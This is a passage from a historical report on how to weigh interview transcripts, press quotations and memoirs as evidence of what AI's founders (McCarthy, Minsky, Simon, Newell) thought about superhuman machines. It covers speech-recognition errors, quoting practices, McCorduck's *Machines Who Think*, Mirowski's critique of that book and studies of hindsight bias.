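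Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, tested eight versions of Whisper on nine and a half minutes of an interview from New Zealand. The speaker mixed English with Cantonese, the related Taishanese, and Māori. The error rate ranged from 12% to 41%, depending on the version and the settings. The best result still had about 145 errors in 1,198 words, and the same version's error rate rose to 30% when the researchers specified English as the language. Two versions turned a Cantonese phrase meaning "go to hell" into "New Zealand", which hardly anyone would notice without listening to the recording, because the interview was about growing up Chinese in New Zealand.

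One short passage from one man can't give an error rate for other interviews, and transcripts of American computer scientists speaking only English should contain fewer mistakes. But programs also invent fluent text, which is a wider problem. Wright, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound*, tested several programs on nearly ten hours of recordings from an archive of poetry readings and discussions. Whisper was the most accurate open-source program, as long as users avoided its hallucinations, or text with no basis in the sound. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares nine dictation setups. One of them, Whisper-1, had the lowest error rate on English spoken in quiet conditions, 5.5%, but it produced text for every clip that contained no speech. A reader should therefore be especially wary of a machine transcript where the recording has a long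 silence, such as after an awkward question.

These programs are still very useful for searching recordings. Wong and colleagues estimated that transcribing their 12 hours and 42 minutes of interviews by hand would take 508 hours, and Whisper took five hours. A historian with a hundred hours of untranscribed tape should run such a program, search the output, and listen to the matching passages.

### McCarthy corrects his transcript

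Aspray interviewed McCarthy on 2 March 1989. McCarthy's letter to Norberg about the transcript is in a file dated 26 January 1990, almost eleven months later. McCarthy (1990) wrote that the transcript had very few errors, mostly in connectives and other words he might have slurred, but that a few changed the meaning.

A single connective can change the attitude a sentence expresses, as in the invented examples "We expected it soon, so nobody worried" and "We expected it soon, but nobody worried." With "so", the expectation explains the calm, while with "but", the calm is surprising and perhaps foolish. A typist who mishears that word changes what the speaker appears to have thought about control, and the sentence still reads well.

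McCarthy's other two complaints were about how he had talked. He thought he had sometimes been so sketchy that someone might misinterpret him in a way he couldn't predict. He also warned that he had not marked his changes of subject well. A reader might think two matters "were connected in my mind", he wrote, when he had merely moved on to something that had just occurred to him.

That warning applies to McCarthy's remark about IBM and machines as smart as people, after which he went back to talking about DARPA. He had said that the order of his remarks is poor evidence of a connection between them, so a claim that he thought public fear had also shaped defence funding would need other evidence.

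McCarthy also asked Norberg to change "notify" to "consult" in the conditions for quoting him, because people might get a more accurate result if they checked with him first. He did not claim any right to refuse permission, and he didn't expect quotations to seriously embarrass him very often. This seems a fair arrangement, but nobody has been able to consult him since he died in 2011. Writers who want to know what he meant now have to compare the passage with his letters, papers and other interviews.

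The letter does not list the errors, so a reader would need the tape or a marked-up copy to find out which words McCarthy objected to and whether the Institute changed them before releasing the interview. Front matter sometimes indicates that a transcript was edited. The title page of the Computer History Museum's 2007 interview lists Nilsson as interviewer and Dag Spicer as editor, but it doesn't show what Spicer changed.

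An interviewee who corrects a transcript may fix the typist's mistakes, but he may also soften a forecast because it now looks silly, which makes the transcript a less accurate record of the conversation. A clean copy doesn't distinguish the two kinds of change. A transcript of a 1989 interview that the speaker revised in 1990 may contain opinions from either year, and both may be far from what he thought in 1962.

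At the end of the letter, McCarthy asked whether Norberg knew anybody who would pay to copy his laboratory's old computer tapes, which held files going back to 1969. Stanford was about to replace the only computer it had that could read them. Reports and programs from those years are contemporaneous evidence, and no interviewer or typist handled their wording, so they are the next place to check a doubtful sentence from the 1989 transcript.

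### How reporters quote

Journalists often publish an interview within a week, and editors insist that the speaker's words are not changed. *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word*, a Los Angeles Times article, quotes a deputy managing editor of the *Washington Post* on that paper's policy: "you do not change quotes". The article suggests that journalists held this view more firmly after the tape recorder arrived, which is a reason for extra caution with magazine quotations from the 1950s and 1960s.

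In a 1989 study, Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, compared printed quotations from public meetings, hearings and lectures with tape recordings. According to the Deseret News, 60% of the quotations in national publications' reports of the 1984 presidential debates were verbatim, but Arizona newspaper reporters and writers for university publications got only 10% of theirs exactly right. The debate quotations were probably more accurate because millions of people had watched the debates, so reporters could easily check the words and had good reason to.

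Most of the errors were trivial, and Lehrer attributed them to memory. She explained that people can remember the exact wording of about one clause, and after that they remember only the meaning. But some of her examples were more serious. One speaker said "Spanish" and the writer put "Mexican". A presidential candidate asked, "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?" and the printed version made it a statement, "The real question is, will we be better off?" The same kind of error could make a founder of AI who only wondered aloud whether machines would end up in charge appear to have predicted it.

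*Quoting Practices in Written Journalism* (Haapanen, 2017) summarises Lehrer's work and Johnson Barella's (2005) similar study of press conferences and speeches, which found that one quotation in five was verbatim. Lehrer found that the altered quotations were seldom incompatible with what the speaker had intended. On the whole, these studies support relying on a press quotation for the gist of what somebody said, but they give little support to an argument that depends on whether he said "will" or "might".

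Haapanen, a former journalist, also studied private interviews, which are closer to how a magazine would have interviewed Minsky or Simon. He collected recordings of 17 interviews and 3 press conferences in Finland between 2012 and 2014, and compared them with the 21 articles based on them. He then went through the transcripts and articles with 11 of the journalists and asked them to explain their choices. The quotations rarely kept the original wording unchanged. Reporters joined remarks from different parts of a conversation into one quotation, and some quotations contained words that the speaker did not seem to have used. Reporters generally gave more weight to what the article needed than to exactness.

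In one of his examples, a reporter asked a painter of seascapes whether watercolours wouldn't be easier than oils. The painter said no. When the reporter asked why not, she answered that she would tear through the paper, that watercolours didn't suit her, and that she had tried them long ago. The newspaper quoted her as saying, "I'm too temperamental. The paper would be torn with a single brushstroke." She had not called herself temperamental, but the reporter remembered her making theatrical gestures with an imaginary brush and put them into words.

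The newspaper also left out the question, so the painter seems to have brought up her temperament unprompted. Haapanen calls this "monologisation" and found that it was almost universal. For evidence about worry this is a serious loss, since the reader can no longer tell whether a man volunteered his opinion. If a reporter asks, "Could these machines get out of hand?" and a tired professor replies, "I suppose so", the article may have him warning that machines could get out of hand. (This example is invented, but the method is ordinary.)

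Cutting can also rearrange an argument. Language Log's *Omissions and misrepresentations that could influence interpretations* describes an ABC News video that joined parts of two answers so that they looked like one. The man had given them to different questions, with four other questions and answers in between, and the editors had reversed the order of the two parts. Viewers could watch him speak but could not tell which questions he was answering.

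Writers have some reason to tidy quotations. Janet Malcolm of the *New Yorker* called verbatim transcribed speech "tape-recorderese", according to Indiana University Media School's *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?* Listeners accept hesitations and broken phrases as English, but in print these look like a foreign language, and few scientists would want every "uh" published. Jeffrey Masson, a former psychoanalyst, sued Malcolm over what he said were invented and altered quotations. In one of them, he explained that he had changed his middle name because "it sounded better". Language Log's *Jonah Lehrer, Bob Dylan, and journalistic unquotations* notes that on the tapes he gave several reasons, including that he "just liked it". The trial court saw little difference between the two versions, and perhaps there isn't much, but nobody could judge that without the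 tapes.

Speakers often complain of being misquoted. Tillinghast notes in *Newspaper Errors* that news sources in earlier research found at least one mistake in about half of the articles that cited them, and that reporters, when asked, disputed most of these claims. A denial such as Minsky's about *Life* magazine is therefore evidence, but of a fairly common kind, and it needs support from a recording or notes.

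### Jokes, provocations and Minsky

A word-for-word quotation can mislead if the speaker was joking. Haapanen and Perrin (2017), in *Media and Quoting*, point out that intonation, stress and pauses have no exact counterpart in writing. Irony often depends on all three. They also cite research in which direct quotations influenced readers more than paraphrases did, so a quoted joke may well persuade more people than a careful summary of what the speaker believed.

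Among the founders, this matters most for Minsky. The science journalist John Horgan visited him at MIT in May 1993. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan (2026) writes that a former associate of Minsky's begged him not to exploit Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks. The associate told Horgan to ask Minsky whether he meant what he said, and added that "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it".

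We can express the warning with likelihood ratios. Suppose there is an even chance that a provocative man really holds some startling opinion. If he does, there is a 40% chance that he will announce it during an afternoon's talk, and if he doesn't, a 20% chance that he will announce it anyway to see what happens. Hearing it once gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that he believes it from 50% to 67%. Suppose instead that he announces it and then repeats it each time the reporter asks whether he is serious, and that the chance of his doing all this is 30% if he believes it and 3% if he doesn't. That gives a ratio of 10 and raises the probability from 50% to 91%. The numbers are made up, and they would be wrong for a man determined to keep up a tease, but repetition is clearly further evidence that he means it.

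During the visit, Minsky said that people would soon build machines able to carry on science beyond human limits. Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science. Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words." Horgan looked for irony in Minsky's face and found none. Minsky then said that people were just "dressed up chimpanzees" and should create beings smarter than themselves.

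The word "racist" is weak evidence that Minsky thought machines had the same moral standing as human races. He may have meant it, or he may have wanted to jolt a reporter whose question had annoyed him. Horgan's observation of his face is useful, but people can joke with a straight face. The wish for smarter successors is better evidence, because Minsky explained it in other words in the same conversation. Readers can also check it against his article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, which *Scientific American* published in 1994.

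Horgan has published this profile several times, and the quotations have changed a little. In *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, the version he posted just after Minsky's death in 2016, Minsky says, "I think the important thing for us is to grow." The 2026 version omits "I think". In 2016, Minsky also says that a machine built on a true theory of mind "ought to be able to" start as a baby and grow up. In 2026, Horgan writes in his own words that the machine "would" do so, which sounds more like a forecast.

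The paraphrases changed more. In the 2016 version, people will soon create machines "much smarter than us" that can continue doing science. In the 2026 version, they will soon create machines that can surpass us "as scientists". The earlier wording is close to this report's definition of a superhuman machine, while the later one could describe a machine that excels only at research. Both paraphrases are in Horgan's words, including "soon", so nobody should quote either as Minsky's forecast. The changes are ordinary edits to his own prose, and none seems unfair to Minsky. Both versions derive from Horgan's book *The End of Science* (1996), so anyone who needs the exact wording should start there and then ask about his tapes or notes.

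### A checklist for quoting from a transcript

1. Record where the words come from: the speaker, the interviewer, the date of the conversation, the page and the archive's number. The Charles Babbage Institute supplies a model citation for each interview, and McCarthy's is OH 156.

2. Copy the question along with the answer. If there is no room to print it, tell the reader what the speaker was replying to.

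3. Find out who made the transcript and who corrected it. Look for an editor's name on the title page, and search the speaker's letters for complaints.

4. Listen to the recording whenever the point depends on a small word, such as "not", "but", "so" or "might". For a machine transcript, listen every time, and start a minute early to be sure who is speaking.

5. Keep "I think", "perhaps" and "although I doubt it". Mark every cut, and never join sentences from two answers inside one pair of quotation marks.

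6. Be careful with connections between neighbouring remarks. If the speaker didn't say "because", the writer quoting him shouldn't either.

7. If the remark is startling, look for laughter, a challenge from the interviewer, or a calmer statement of the same opinion elsewhere. Prefer the calmer statement, even if it makes a duller quotation.

8. Treat words from a newspaper or magazine as the reporter's version. "*Life* quoted Minsky as saying" is safer than "Minsky said", and costs only a few more words.

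9. If the speaker is alive, send him the passage and ask what he meant. Keep his reply separate, with its own date, because it is a new piece of retrospective evidence and can't change what he said the first time.

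## McCorduck's Machines Who Think checked against her interviews

Most later histories of AI follow the outline of *Machines Who Think*, so much of what people now believe about the founders comes from it. McCorduck gave her interview tapes to an archive, so readers can check the book against them, which they can't do with most magazine profiles. In 2003 Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics at the University of Notre Dame, reported on material in the transcripts that she had left out. His complaint is about why the founders wanted thinking machines, and one of the remarks he printed mentions machines as a threat.

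### How she got the interviews

McCorduck's memoir *This Could Be Important* (2019), which quotes at length from her old journals, dates the idea for *Machines Who Think* to July 1973, when she and her husband, the computer scientist Joseph Traub, were spending the summer at Stanford. She had thought of writing a novel about the unusual people she knew in AI, but a history seemed easier because she could interview a few of them and splice the interviews together. Edward Feigenbaum, whom she had once worked for at Stanford, arranged a lunch with McCarthy. McCarthy told her it was too soon for a history because the major ideas had not yet emerged, but he talked for nearly four hours and agreed to cooperate.

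In Pittsburgh McCorduck was even closer to her subjects. Her husband, Traub, had become head of Carnegie Mellon's computer science department in 1971, with Newell as his mentor. She taught English across town at the University of Pittsburgh (Aupperlee, 2021, *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity*). She suspected that Newell and Simon went along with the book partly to keep her busy, so that she wouldn't pull her husband away to a nicer city. Simon walked home past her house and stopped for a sherry almost every week. In 1976 she and Simon started a discussion group of eight, including the Newells, that met monthly for about two years. When she came up for tenure in 1978, Simon wrote a letter supporting her.

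Money was harder to find. The National Science Foundation objected that McCorduck was a writer, not a historian of science, and the National Endowment for the Humanities turned her down at once. Claims that the Endowment paid for the interviews are therefore doubtful, though it may have paid for something later, such as the care of the collection. An anonymous donor at MIT then provided the money. After the book came out, she learned that the donor was Fredkin, whom she had interviewed. She could hardly have flattered him out of gratitude if she didn't know, but his funding is still relevant when weighing the book as evidence.

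In the autumn of 1977 McCorduck gave the draft of Machines Who Think to Newell, Simon and Minsky. Newell sent four single-spaced pages of comments, then more by an early form of email. Simon sent two pages and wrote an obscenity in the margin beside a remark by Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic. Minsky wrote "Just lovely", which made her wonder whether he had read it, although he commented in detail later. According to her journal, Newell discussed how she came across as the narrator, and Simon disputed her account of how people had received his work, but she later told a critic that the three had read the draft for technical content only.

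The memoir is frank, but its dates need checking. McCorduck wrote that her interviews around MIT began in March 1975 and that Minsky's was among the first, but Mirowski cites a transcript of her interview with Minsky dated 12 October 1974. On a web page about the anniversary edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck (2004) put McCarthy's emergency landing in Alaska in the early summer of 1974, whereas in the memoir he had recovered from it by a lunch in July 1973. The memoir is probably right, because she had her journal beside her when she wrote it. The interview collection is usually dated 1974 and 1975, but she interviewed Dreyfus on 21 July 1976.

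### What she set out to show

McCorduck wanted to show in *Machines Who Think* that people have had the urge to create intelligence outside the human skull for as long as they have told stories, and that a science was at last satisfying it. The table of contents includes a short summary of each chapter, and the first one calls AI "only the latest, though the most successful, instance of a long Western tradition".

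McCorduck divided attitudes to artificial minds into the Hellenic and the Hebraic. She associated the Hellenic attitude, delight, with the robots in Homer that help the god Hephaestus at his forge, and the Hebraic attitude, fear of sacrilege, with the commandment against graven images. She discusses the critics of AI in a part of the book called "Resistance".

This scheme is poorly suited to sorting opinions about superhuman machines, though it is a lively way to arrange three thousand years of stories. Good would count as Hellenic because he wanted an ultraintelligent machine soon, but the scheme has no category for a worry about control that has nothing to do with blasphemy, or for a person who simply wanted better planning software.

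McCorduck's own opinions probably affected what she asked. She called herself agnostic about whether the science was sound, but in the memoir she says that she shared the founders' optimism, thought of more intelligence as being like more virtue, and saw only people who said AI could never be done as adversaries. Looking back, she couldn't explain how she had failed to see that AI would bring ordinary human flaws with it. An interviewer with these views would be more likely to ask a founder whether he could succeed than how he would stop a machine that worked too well.

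In chapter 13, McCorduck asks whether people can really create artificial intelligence and, if they can, whether they should. According to her summary, the chapter also reviews Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the best-known attack on the field from inside computing, and the replies to it. In chapter 14, "Forging the Gods", she appraises the claim that a physical system can embody symbols, and ends by speculating about the future. The chapter titles, the two attitudes and the speculation are McCorduck's framing, so it would be a mistake to cite them as the founders' opinions.

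### What the founders told her

McCorduck's memoir contains some of the best evidence from her years among the founders of AI. It gives dates for several remarks and makes clear who chose the words.

| Person | Remark | Whose words | Date | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | A technological headache has a technological solution | His phrase, in her journal | July 1973 | Control, loosely |
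| Simon | People should vote on whether machines that share and better preserve human values may replace them | Her summary, in her journal | 3 November 1974 | Value |
| Newell | Machines will go on getting smarter and leave people little to do | Quoted speech, in the memoir | Mid-1970s | Possibility |
| Newell | Computing could build an enchanted land, but people must first overcome dangers | Mostly her summary of a public talk | September 1976 | Value and control |
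| Fredkin | Mature AIs would find people dull | Her paraphrase, in the memoir | Before 1979 | Value and control |

The entry about Simon is the most interesting. He called the machines "beasties" and the vote on replacing people with them his referendum. He was astonished that McCorduck did not reject the idea out of hand. He had tried it on other people too, and had nearly been thrown out of a dinner party at Yale for raising it. The entry is unusually good evidence because she wrote it privately in 1974, with no other intermediary between Simon's talk and the written account. It shows that he thought the idea was worth arguing about and enjoyed the argument.

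The story doesn't show how Simon would have voted. He kept proposing the vote even though it nearly got him thrown out of dinner, so he may well have been teasing. Holding a vote on whether to allow machines to replace people also assumes that people will still be in charge when the machines are ready, an assumption he may never have examined. In 2019 McCorduck added that Simon would have agreed that the machines might have values of their own, but he had died eighteen years earlier, so this is evidence of what she thought.

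Newell's remark is blunter. He repeated the usual comforting line that machines would do what they do best and people would do what people do best, and then said, "But that's bullshit." In his view, there wouldn't be much left for humans to do. McCorduck does not say whether the remark came from a tape, a journal or memory, or whether the prospect troubled him. In a public lecture at around the same time, Newell compared computing to the enchantments in fairy tales, where people must pass through trials and grow wiser before they get the prize. A reader could find a worry about control in that, but it is a very general one, and speakers at celebratory dinners often say that we must all grow in wisdom.

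Fredkin went further than either. He also suggested that machines might keep people as pets, which would mean people no longer decided anything. McCorduck gives no timescale for these machines and doesn't indicate whether he minded. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fredkin liked what he called crackpot ideas and paid for her book because he thought it was one. A paraphrase therefore loses his tone of voice, which matters a good deal here.

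Near the end of the memoir McCorduck asked why none of the four chief founders had shared the fears that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk expressed decades later. She answered that success had seemed very far off, so it was better to leave the problems to the people who would have to face them. She added that the founders were realists who thought technology had, on balance, done people enormous good.

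That explanation came after all four had died. It fits McCarthy well but not Simon, who by McCorduck's account predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human job within twenty years. If he believed that, his calm can't have come from thinking that success was far away. McCorduck says she came across this forecast only after *Machines Who Think*, where Simon had explained his four narrower predictions of 1957. She therefore wrote the book without the boldest dated statement by the founder she knew best.

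### Mirowski goes back to the transcripts

Mirowski reviewed the book for *AI Magazine* nearly twenty-five years after its publication. He thought its account was coloured by McCorduck's friendships at Carnegie Mellon, which she had not fully disclosed, and that Simon's viewpoint dominated it "in ways both big and small". As examples, he listed the central place it gives to programs that manipulate symbols, its disdain for philosophers, and its choice of the Dartmouth workshop as the turning point. He also objected to McCorduck's summary of John von Neumann's view, which was that computers would never be able to "think". Mirowski replied that von Neumann doubted only that machines should be copies of people.

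His larger criticism was that she had left out operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military and business operations. He found only two mentions of it in the book, one in a comment about the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage and one in a passing note about where Simon gave his famous lecture. Yet Simon wrote in 1987 that the history of AI goes back almost to the beginnings of operations research, and that people used methods from both side by side on management problems in the decade after 1955.

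Mirowski built a different history on this. By the mid-1950s, he argued, operations researchers were doing well with routine, well-specified problems but risked ending up with the same status as accountants. Newell and Simon wanted to work on the vague, strategic problems that generals and chief executives face, and they needed programs that could imitate intuition to do so. Mirowski thought this explained several facts that fit poorly with McCorduck's story. Some of the first universities to take up AI housed it in their business schools, and military offices funded it. The program that Newell and Simon brought to Dartmouth came out of RAND, a centre of operations research, where a group called "Applied Robotology" had met in 1950. Britain, where operations research had stayed low-tech, fell behind in AI despite an early lead in cybernetics.

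Mirowski's best evidence comes from J. C. Shaw, the RAND programmer who wrote that program with Newell and Simon. Shaw told McCorduck on 16 June 1975 that he had seen AI "not as the threat continually written about in science fiction" but as a way past the limits of operations research and the well-specified problems that computers could then handle. Mirowski says Shaw was explicitly rejecting McCorduck's story, and that she passed over such comments when they came up in the interviews.

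Shaw's remarks about operations research contradict McCorduck's claim that AI "did not originate in the search for solutions to practical problems", because Shaw, one of the three people who wrote AI's first working program, was describing a practical problem. His remarks about science fiction are consistent with her account of an ancient wish to build minds, since somebody can, like McCorduck herself, have that wish without regarding the result as a threat.

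For the study of attitudes to superhuman machines, though, the mention of science fiction is valuable because it shows that Shaw knew the idea of AI as a threat, and that in 1975 he said he hadn't thought of his work that way. He was recalling opinions from up to twenty years earlier, and he didn't say that such machines would be safe. Mirowski doesn't print McCorduck's question. If she had asked whether stories of runaway machines ever worried him, Shaw gave a direct answer about value and perhaps control. But he may only have been looking for a way to introduce operations research, in which case the threat may have been little more than an opening contrast. Mirowski cites page 31 of the transcript, so the question could be checked there.

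### How far the charge holds

Two of Mirowski's accusations are hard to reconcile. If Simon's opinions dominated the book, it is strange that the book omits something that Simon, by Mirowski's own account, said many times. Mirowski noticed this and called it unaccountable. A simpler explanation is that McCorduck chose material to fit her theme, the fulfilment of an old dream, and factory scheduling didn't fit. Her memoir supports Mirowski on the facts, since it quotes Simon telling her that he and Newell had come out of "the behavioral sciences, economics, and operations research".

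Selection of this kind can distort a book in which every quotation is accurate. Suppose that the transcripts hold fifty remarks about the dream of making minds and fifty about practical problems, and that the author prints one in five of the remarks that suit her theme and one in fifty of the rest. The book then has ten remarks about the dream and one about practical problems. A reader who counts them will think that the founders were ten to one for the dream. (The figures are invented.)

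McCorduck's journal for October 1977 gives a rare view of how Simon influenced her book. Simon thought her draft understated how important people at Dartmouth had found the model of thinking that he and Newell presented there. He and McCorduck went over an early version of Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* together, and he conceded that it didn't support his view. She then rewrote the chapter to say that the meeting had heralded a great change, though the participants hadn't recognised it. Before the book went to print, she telephoned Simon to check that the new wording sounded plausible, a chance that no critic of AI seems to have had.

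Other founders were not entirely pleased with the book, which suggests that McCorduck didn't write it to their order. Newell praised it warmly but told her that she shouldn't have ignored linguistics and psychology, because "it distorts things improperly". McCarthy said at an anniversary of his laboratory that the existing histories weren't very good, and she concluded that he must never have liked hers.

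Mirowski had a history of his own to promote, and the review cites his 2002 book *Machine Dreams* for background on operations research. His account works best for Newell, Simon and Shaw, who all worked at RAND. It works less well for McCarthy, who got the idea of AI from a symposium about brains and computers, or for Minsky, who came to it through McCulloch's work on nerve cells. Mirowski answers that both began their careers close to von Neumann, a major figure in operations research. But von Neumann was also a major figure in many other fields, so their closeness to him is weak evidence that operations research led them to AI. It is a little odd that Mirowski accuses McCorduck of seeing the whole field through Simon's eyes, since his own history fits Simon's group best.

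Mirowski argues that Newell and Simon deliberately stayed vague about whether they wanted to copy human intelligence or build tools to assist it, and he cites a later admission by Newell. If he is right, a public statement that machines will "replace" people is hard to interpret. It could mean that a program will take over a job in a company, which is how he reads much of their early work, or it could mean what Simon meant by his referendum. Readers can tell which only from the context, because the word alone is no evidence that the speaker had superhuman machines in mind.

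Minsky made a similar point to McCorduck in 1974, in another passage that Mirowski prints. He said that Newell and Simon had "always pretended" to be interested in how humans work, and that his own group had pretended not to care very much. Although Minsky was plainly enjoying himself, the transcript records his own words, so it is better evidence than what Norberg told Newell about him in 1991.

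McCorduck's web page for the anniversary edition quotes Mirowski's review, crediting *AI Magazine* but not naming him. The quoted passage praises her powers of observation and says that the book became the template for most later histories, but it ends just before his criticism begins.

### The wish to forge the gods

The best-known sentence attributed to the book is that AI began with an ancient wish to forge the gods. Aupperlee quotes it in Carnegie Mellon's obituary of McCorduck, which calls the book a novel. Lex Fridman introduced it in 2019 with the words "something like", and neither he nor Aupperlee gives a page number.

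On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked McCorduck whether the founders had a spiritual craving to create something greater than ourselves. She replied, "For those guys, I don't think so." She said Newell and Simon were psychologists who wanted to simulate aspects of human intelligence and found they could do it on a computer. She said Minsky thought it was a really cool thing to do, and McCarthy, who had heard a lecture as a student, thought it would be fun.

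Her answer came forty years after the book, but it deserves some weight because she had known all four men well and was speaking against her own most quotable line. Later in the interview, when Fridman began to suggest that the founding fathers had been too busy to think about the larger significance of their work, she corrected him. She said they had thought about it pretty early on, though in a different way from her. McCarthy in particular saw the technology as a great boon for human beings, which was reason enough to build it.

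McCorduck's thesis and the founders' denials can both be true. A culture may have told stories about artificial minds for three thousand years, and those stories may have prepared people to fund such machines and read about them, while the men who wrote the programs were just having fun. But then interviews with those men aren't evidence for or against the thesis. If a founder had said he dreamed of making a god, McCorduck could have quoted him in support, and if he said he only wanted to prove theorems, she could still say he belonged to the tradition without knowing it.

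Feigenbaum, one of McCorduck's main witnesses, told her when the book came out that he thought the historical material at the front was baloney, and he changed his mind only ten years later. The sentence about forging gods expresses McCorduck's literary theme, which Feigenbaum rejected at the time, so it doesn't show that the founders wanted superhuman machines.

### Dreyfus and Weizenbaum

McCorduck gave Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a chapter called "L'Affaire Dreyfus". In her summary, she calls him the field's bitterest critic and reports that a computer walloped him at chess. She presents him as someone committed to a view who finds only what he expects to find, but she is fairer than the chapter title suggests, because she adds that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same.

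McCorduck's memoir is much harsher on Dreyfus. She calls his contribution to the debate "finally inconsequential" and says she treated him respectfully in the book but told the truth, which often made him look foolish. They had met on a panel at Berkeley in May 1976, which she opened by comparing philosophers who say machines can't think with the nineteenth-century experts who said the same of women. The audience laughed and Dreyfus was furious. She interviewed him two months later and found him likeable. She wrote that he admitted he had no answer to some of her questions.

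The evidence has gone against Dreyfus's claims about what machines could do, but it supports him better on timing. He once rang a radio programme to gloat that the best driverless car in a desert race had managed only 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course, and several cars finished the course the next year. Muehlhauser's impression from the histories is that some of the earliest researchers thought human-level machines might be only a couple of decades away. He suggests that this optimism came partly from a belief that solving chess might be roughly equivalent to solving AI in general, citing a 1983 book by Feigenbaum and McCorduck. Dreyfus had been telling such researchers since the early 1960s that they were moving too fast. He was closer to the truth than they were on that point, even though he lost a game of chess to a program.

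McCorduck's book was rougher on Weizenbaum, suggesting that he had turned to moral criticism because he could no longer do science. He telephoned from Berlin in November 1979 to object. Among other things, he said she had misquoted him, and he demanded to know who had told her that he envied another researcher's work. She refused to say because she had promised confidentiality. The guess may be right, but an anonymous colleague's opinion of his motives has no bearing on whether his warnings were sound. The episode does show how insiders talked about someone who raised moral objections to AI in the 1970s, so a founder with private doubts would have had some reason to keep them to himself.

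### What speaks for the book

McCorduck defended her interviews by arguing that they came early. The field was young, few outsiders had heard of it, and nearly all the scientists were in robust middle age with more work ahead of them. Their explanations were therefore "spontaneous, provisional". In the memoir she adds that she asked them questions nobody had asked before.

This is a strong defence, because people who tell a story for thirty years tend to polish it, and by 1989 these men had told theirs often.

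The advantage is smaller for the 1950s. In the book's most famous anecdote, Feigenbaum told McCorduck that Simon walked into class in January 1956 and announced that over Christmas he and Newell had invented a thinking machine. When she repeated this to Simon, he laughed and said, "Did I say that?" Feigenbaum may well have been right, since a student is more likely than a professor to remember such a remark. But the words people now attribute to Simon come from Feigenbaum's memory some eighteen years later, and Simon couldn't confirm them.

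The archive is a better defence than the early dates. It holds McCorduck's interviews and working drafts, and she intended Simon's marked-up copy of the manuscript to go there too. Few popular historians make it so easy to see what they left out. Mirowski could not have made his case against her without the evidence she kept.

### Rules for citing the book

1. Name the edition. Dreyfus refused permission to reuse his quotations, so the 2004 edition lacks them, and anyone who wants them needs the 1979 one.

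2. Date a remark by the interview. Longterm Wiki mentions a blog post called *Fredkin on AI risk in 1979*. That is the year McCorduck's book came out, and anything Fredkin said in it he had said earlier, probably in 1975.

3. Name everyone who handled the words. "Feigenbaum told McCorduck that Simon said" is clumsy, but "Simon said" is wrong.

4. Use the founders' quoted speech as evidence of what they thought, and McCorduck's narration as evidence of what she thought. The ancient wish, the Hellenic and Hebraic attitudes and the forging of gods all belong to her.

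5. Don't count remarks in the book to find out how common an opinion was. Count them in the transcripts.

6. If an argument depends on one passage, ask Carnegie Mellon for that page of the transcript and the page before it.

7. Take the critics' arguments from their own books. Use McCorduck for how the founders felt about them.

8. In the memoir, prefer a dated journal entry to a remark she places only in "the mid-1970s". She has McCarthy saying that AI might arrive in "four or four hundred years", and the version that a journalist printed in 1977 was five to 500.

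9. When a later history agrees with McCorduck, look in its notes to see whether it relies on her book.

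## Whether founders remembered their own forecasts

A perfect transcript shows what a founder said in an interview, but he may still have remembered wrongly. When Minsky described in the 1990s what he had expected of AI around 1970, he was recalling views he had held more than a quarter of a century earlier, when his published statements were very optimistic. Psychologists study this kind of memory by asking people for an opinion, waiting, and then asking them what they said the first time. Nobody ran that experiment on the founders, but several left enough dated statements for a rough version of it.

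### What the memory experiments found

Early in 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given, or reconstruct them if they had forgotten, and to say which events they thought had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth reported in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) that the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. About two-thirds of them showed this bias after a couple of weeks, and more than four-fifths after several months.

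When the students believed an event had not occurred, they tended to remember giving it a lower probability than they had, but this effect was weaker. The founders' situation is closest to this case, because the human-level machine that some of them expected had not arrived by the time of their interviews. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt a former optimist who recalls having been cautious, but less than its main result suggests.

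People also misremember their past political opinions. In *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes*, Gregory Markus (1986) used a survey of roughly two thousand Americans who had left school in 1965 or were parents of people who had. In 1973 and again in 1982, they placed themselves on seven-point scales for issues such as government help for minorities and the rights of people accused of crimes. In 1982 the interviewers also asked them where they had stood in 1973. On most issues, their recollections followed their 1982 opinions more closely than the answers they had given in 1973. They seem to have started from their current opinions and assumed they had always thought something similar.

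Ulric Neisser's *John Dean's Memory* (1981) compares the Senate testimony of John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, with transcripts of two taped White House conversations. Dean testified in June 1973, in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. His account of the first conversation, from nine months earlier, was mostly wrong even about the gist. He reported praise from Nixon that does not appear in the transcript of that meeting. He was more accurate about the second, in which he had delivered a report he had prepared beforehand. But he was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon was part of it. Neisser concluded that Dean had drawn on the general character of many conversations and attributed it to one of them.

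A newer study, *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), also found hindsight bias when it repeated an early experiment of Fischhoff's with nearly 900 people. Participants who knew how an obscure historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than participants who didn't know, even though they were supposed to ignore what they knew. The difference was around 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' standards. But the participants had never made forecasts of their own, so the replication confirms that knowing an outcome makes it seem more likely in retrospect and provides little evidence about how well people remember their predictions.

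### From students to scientists

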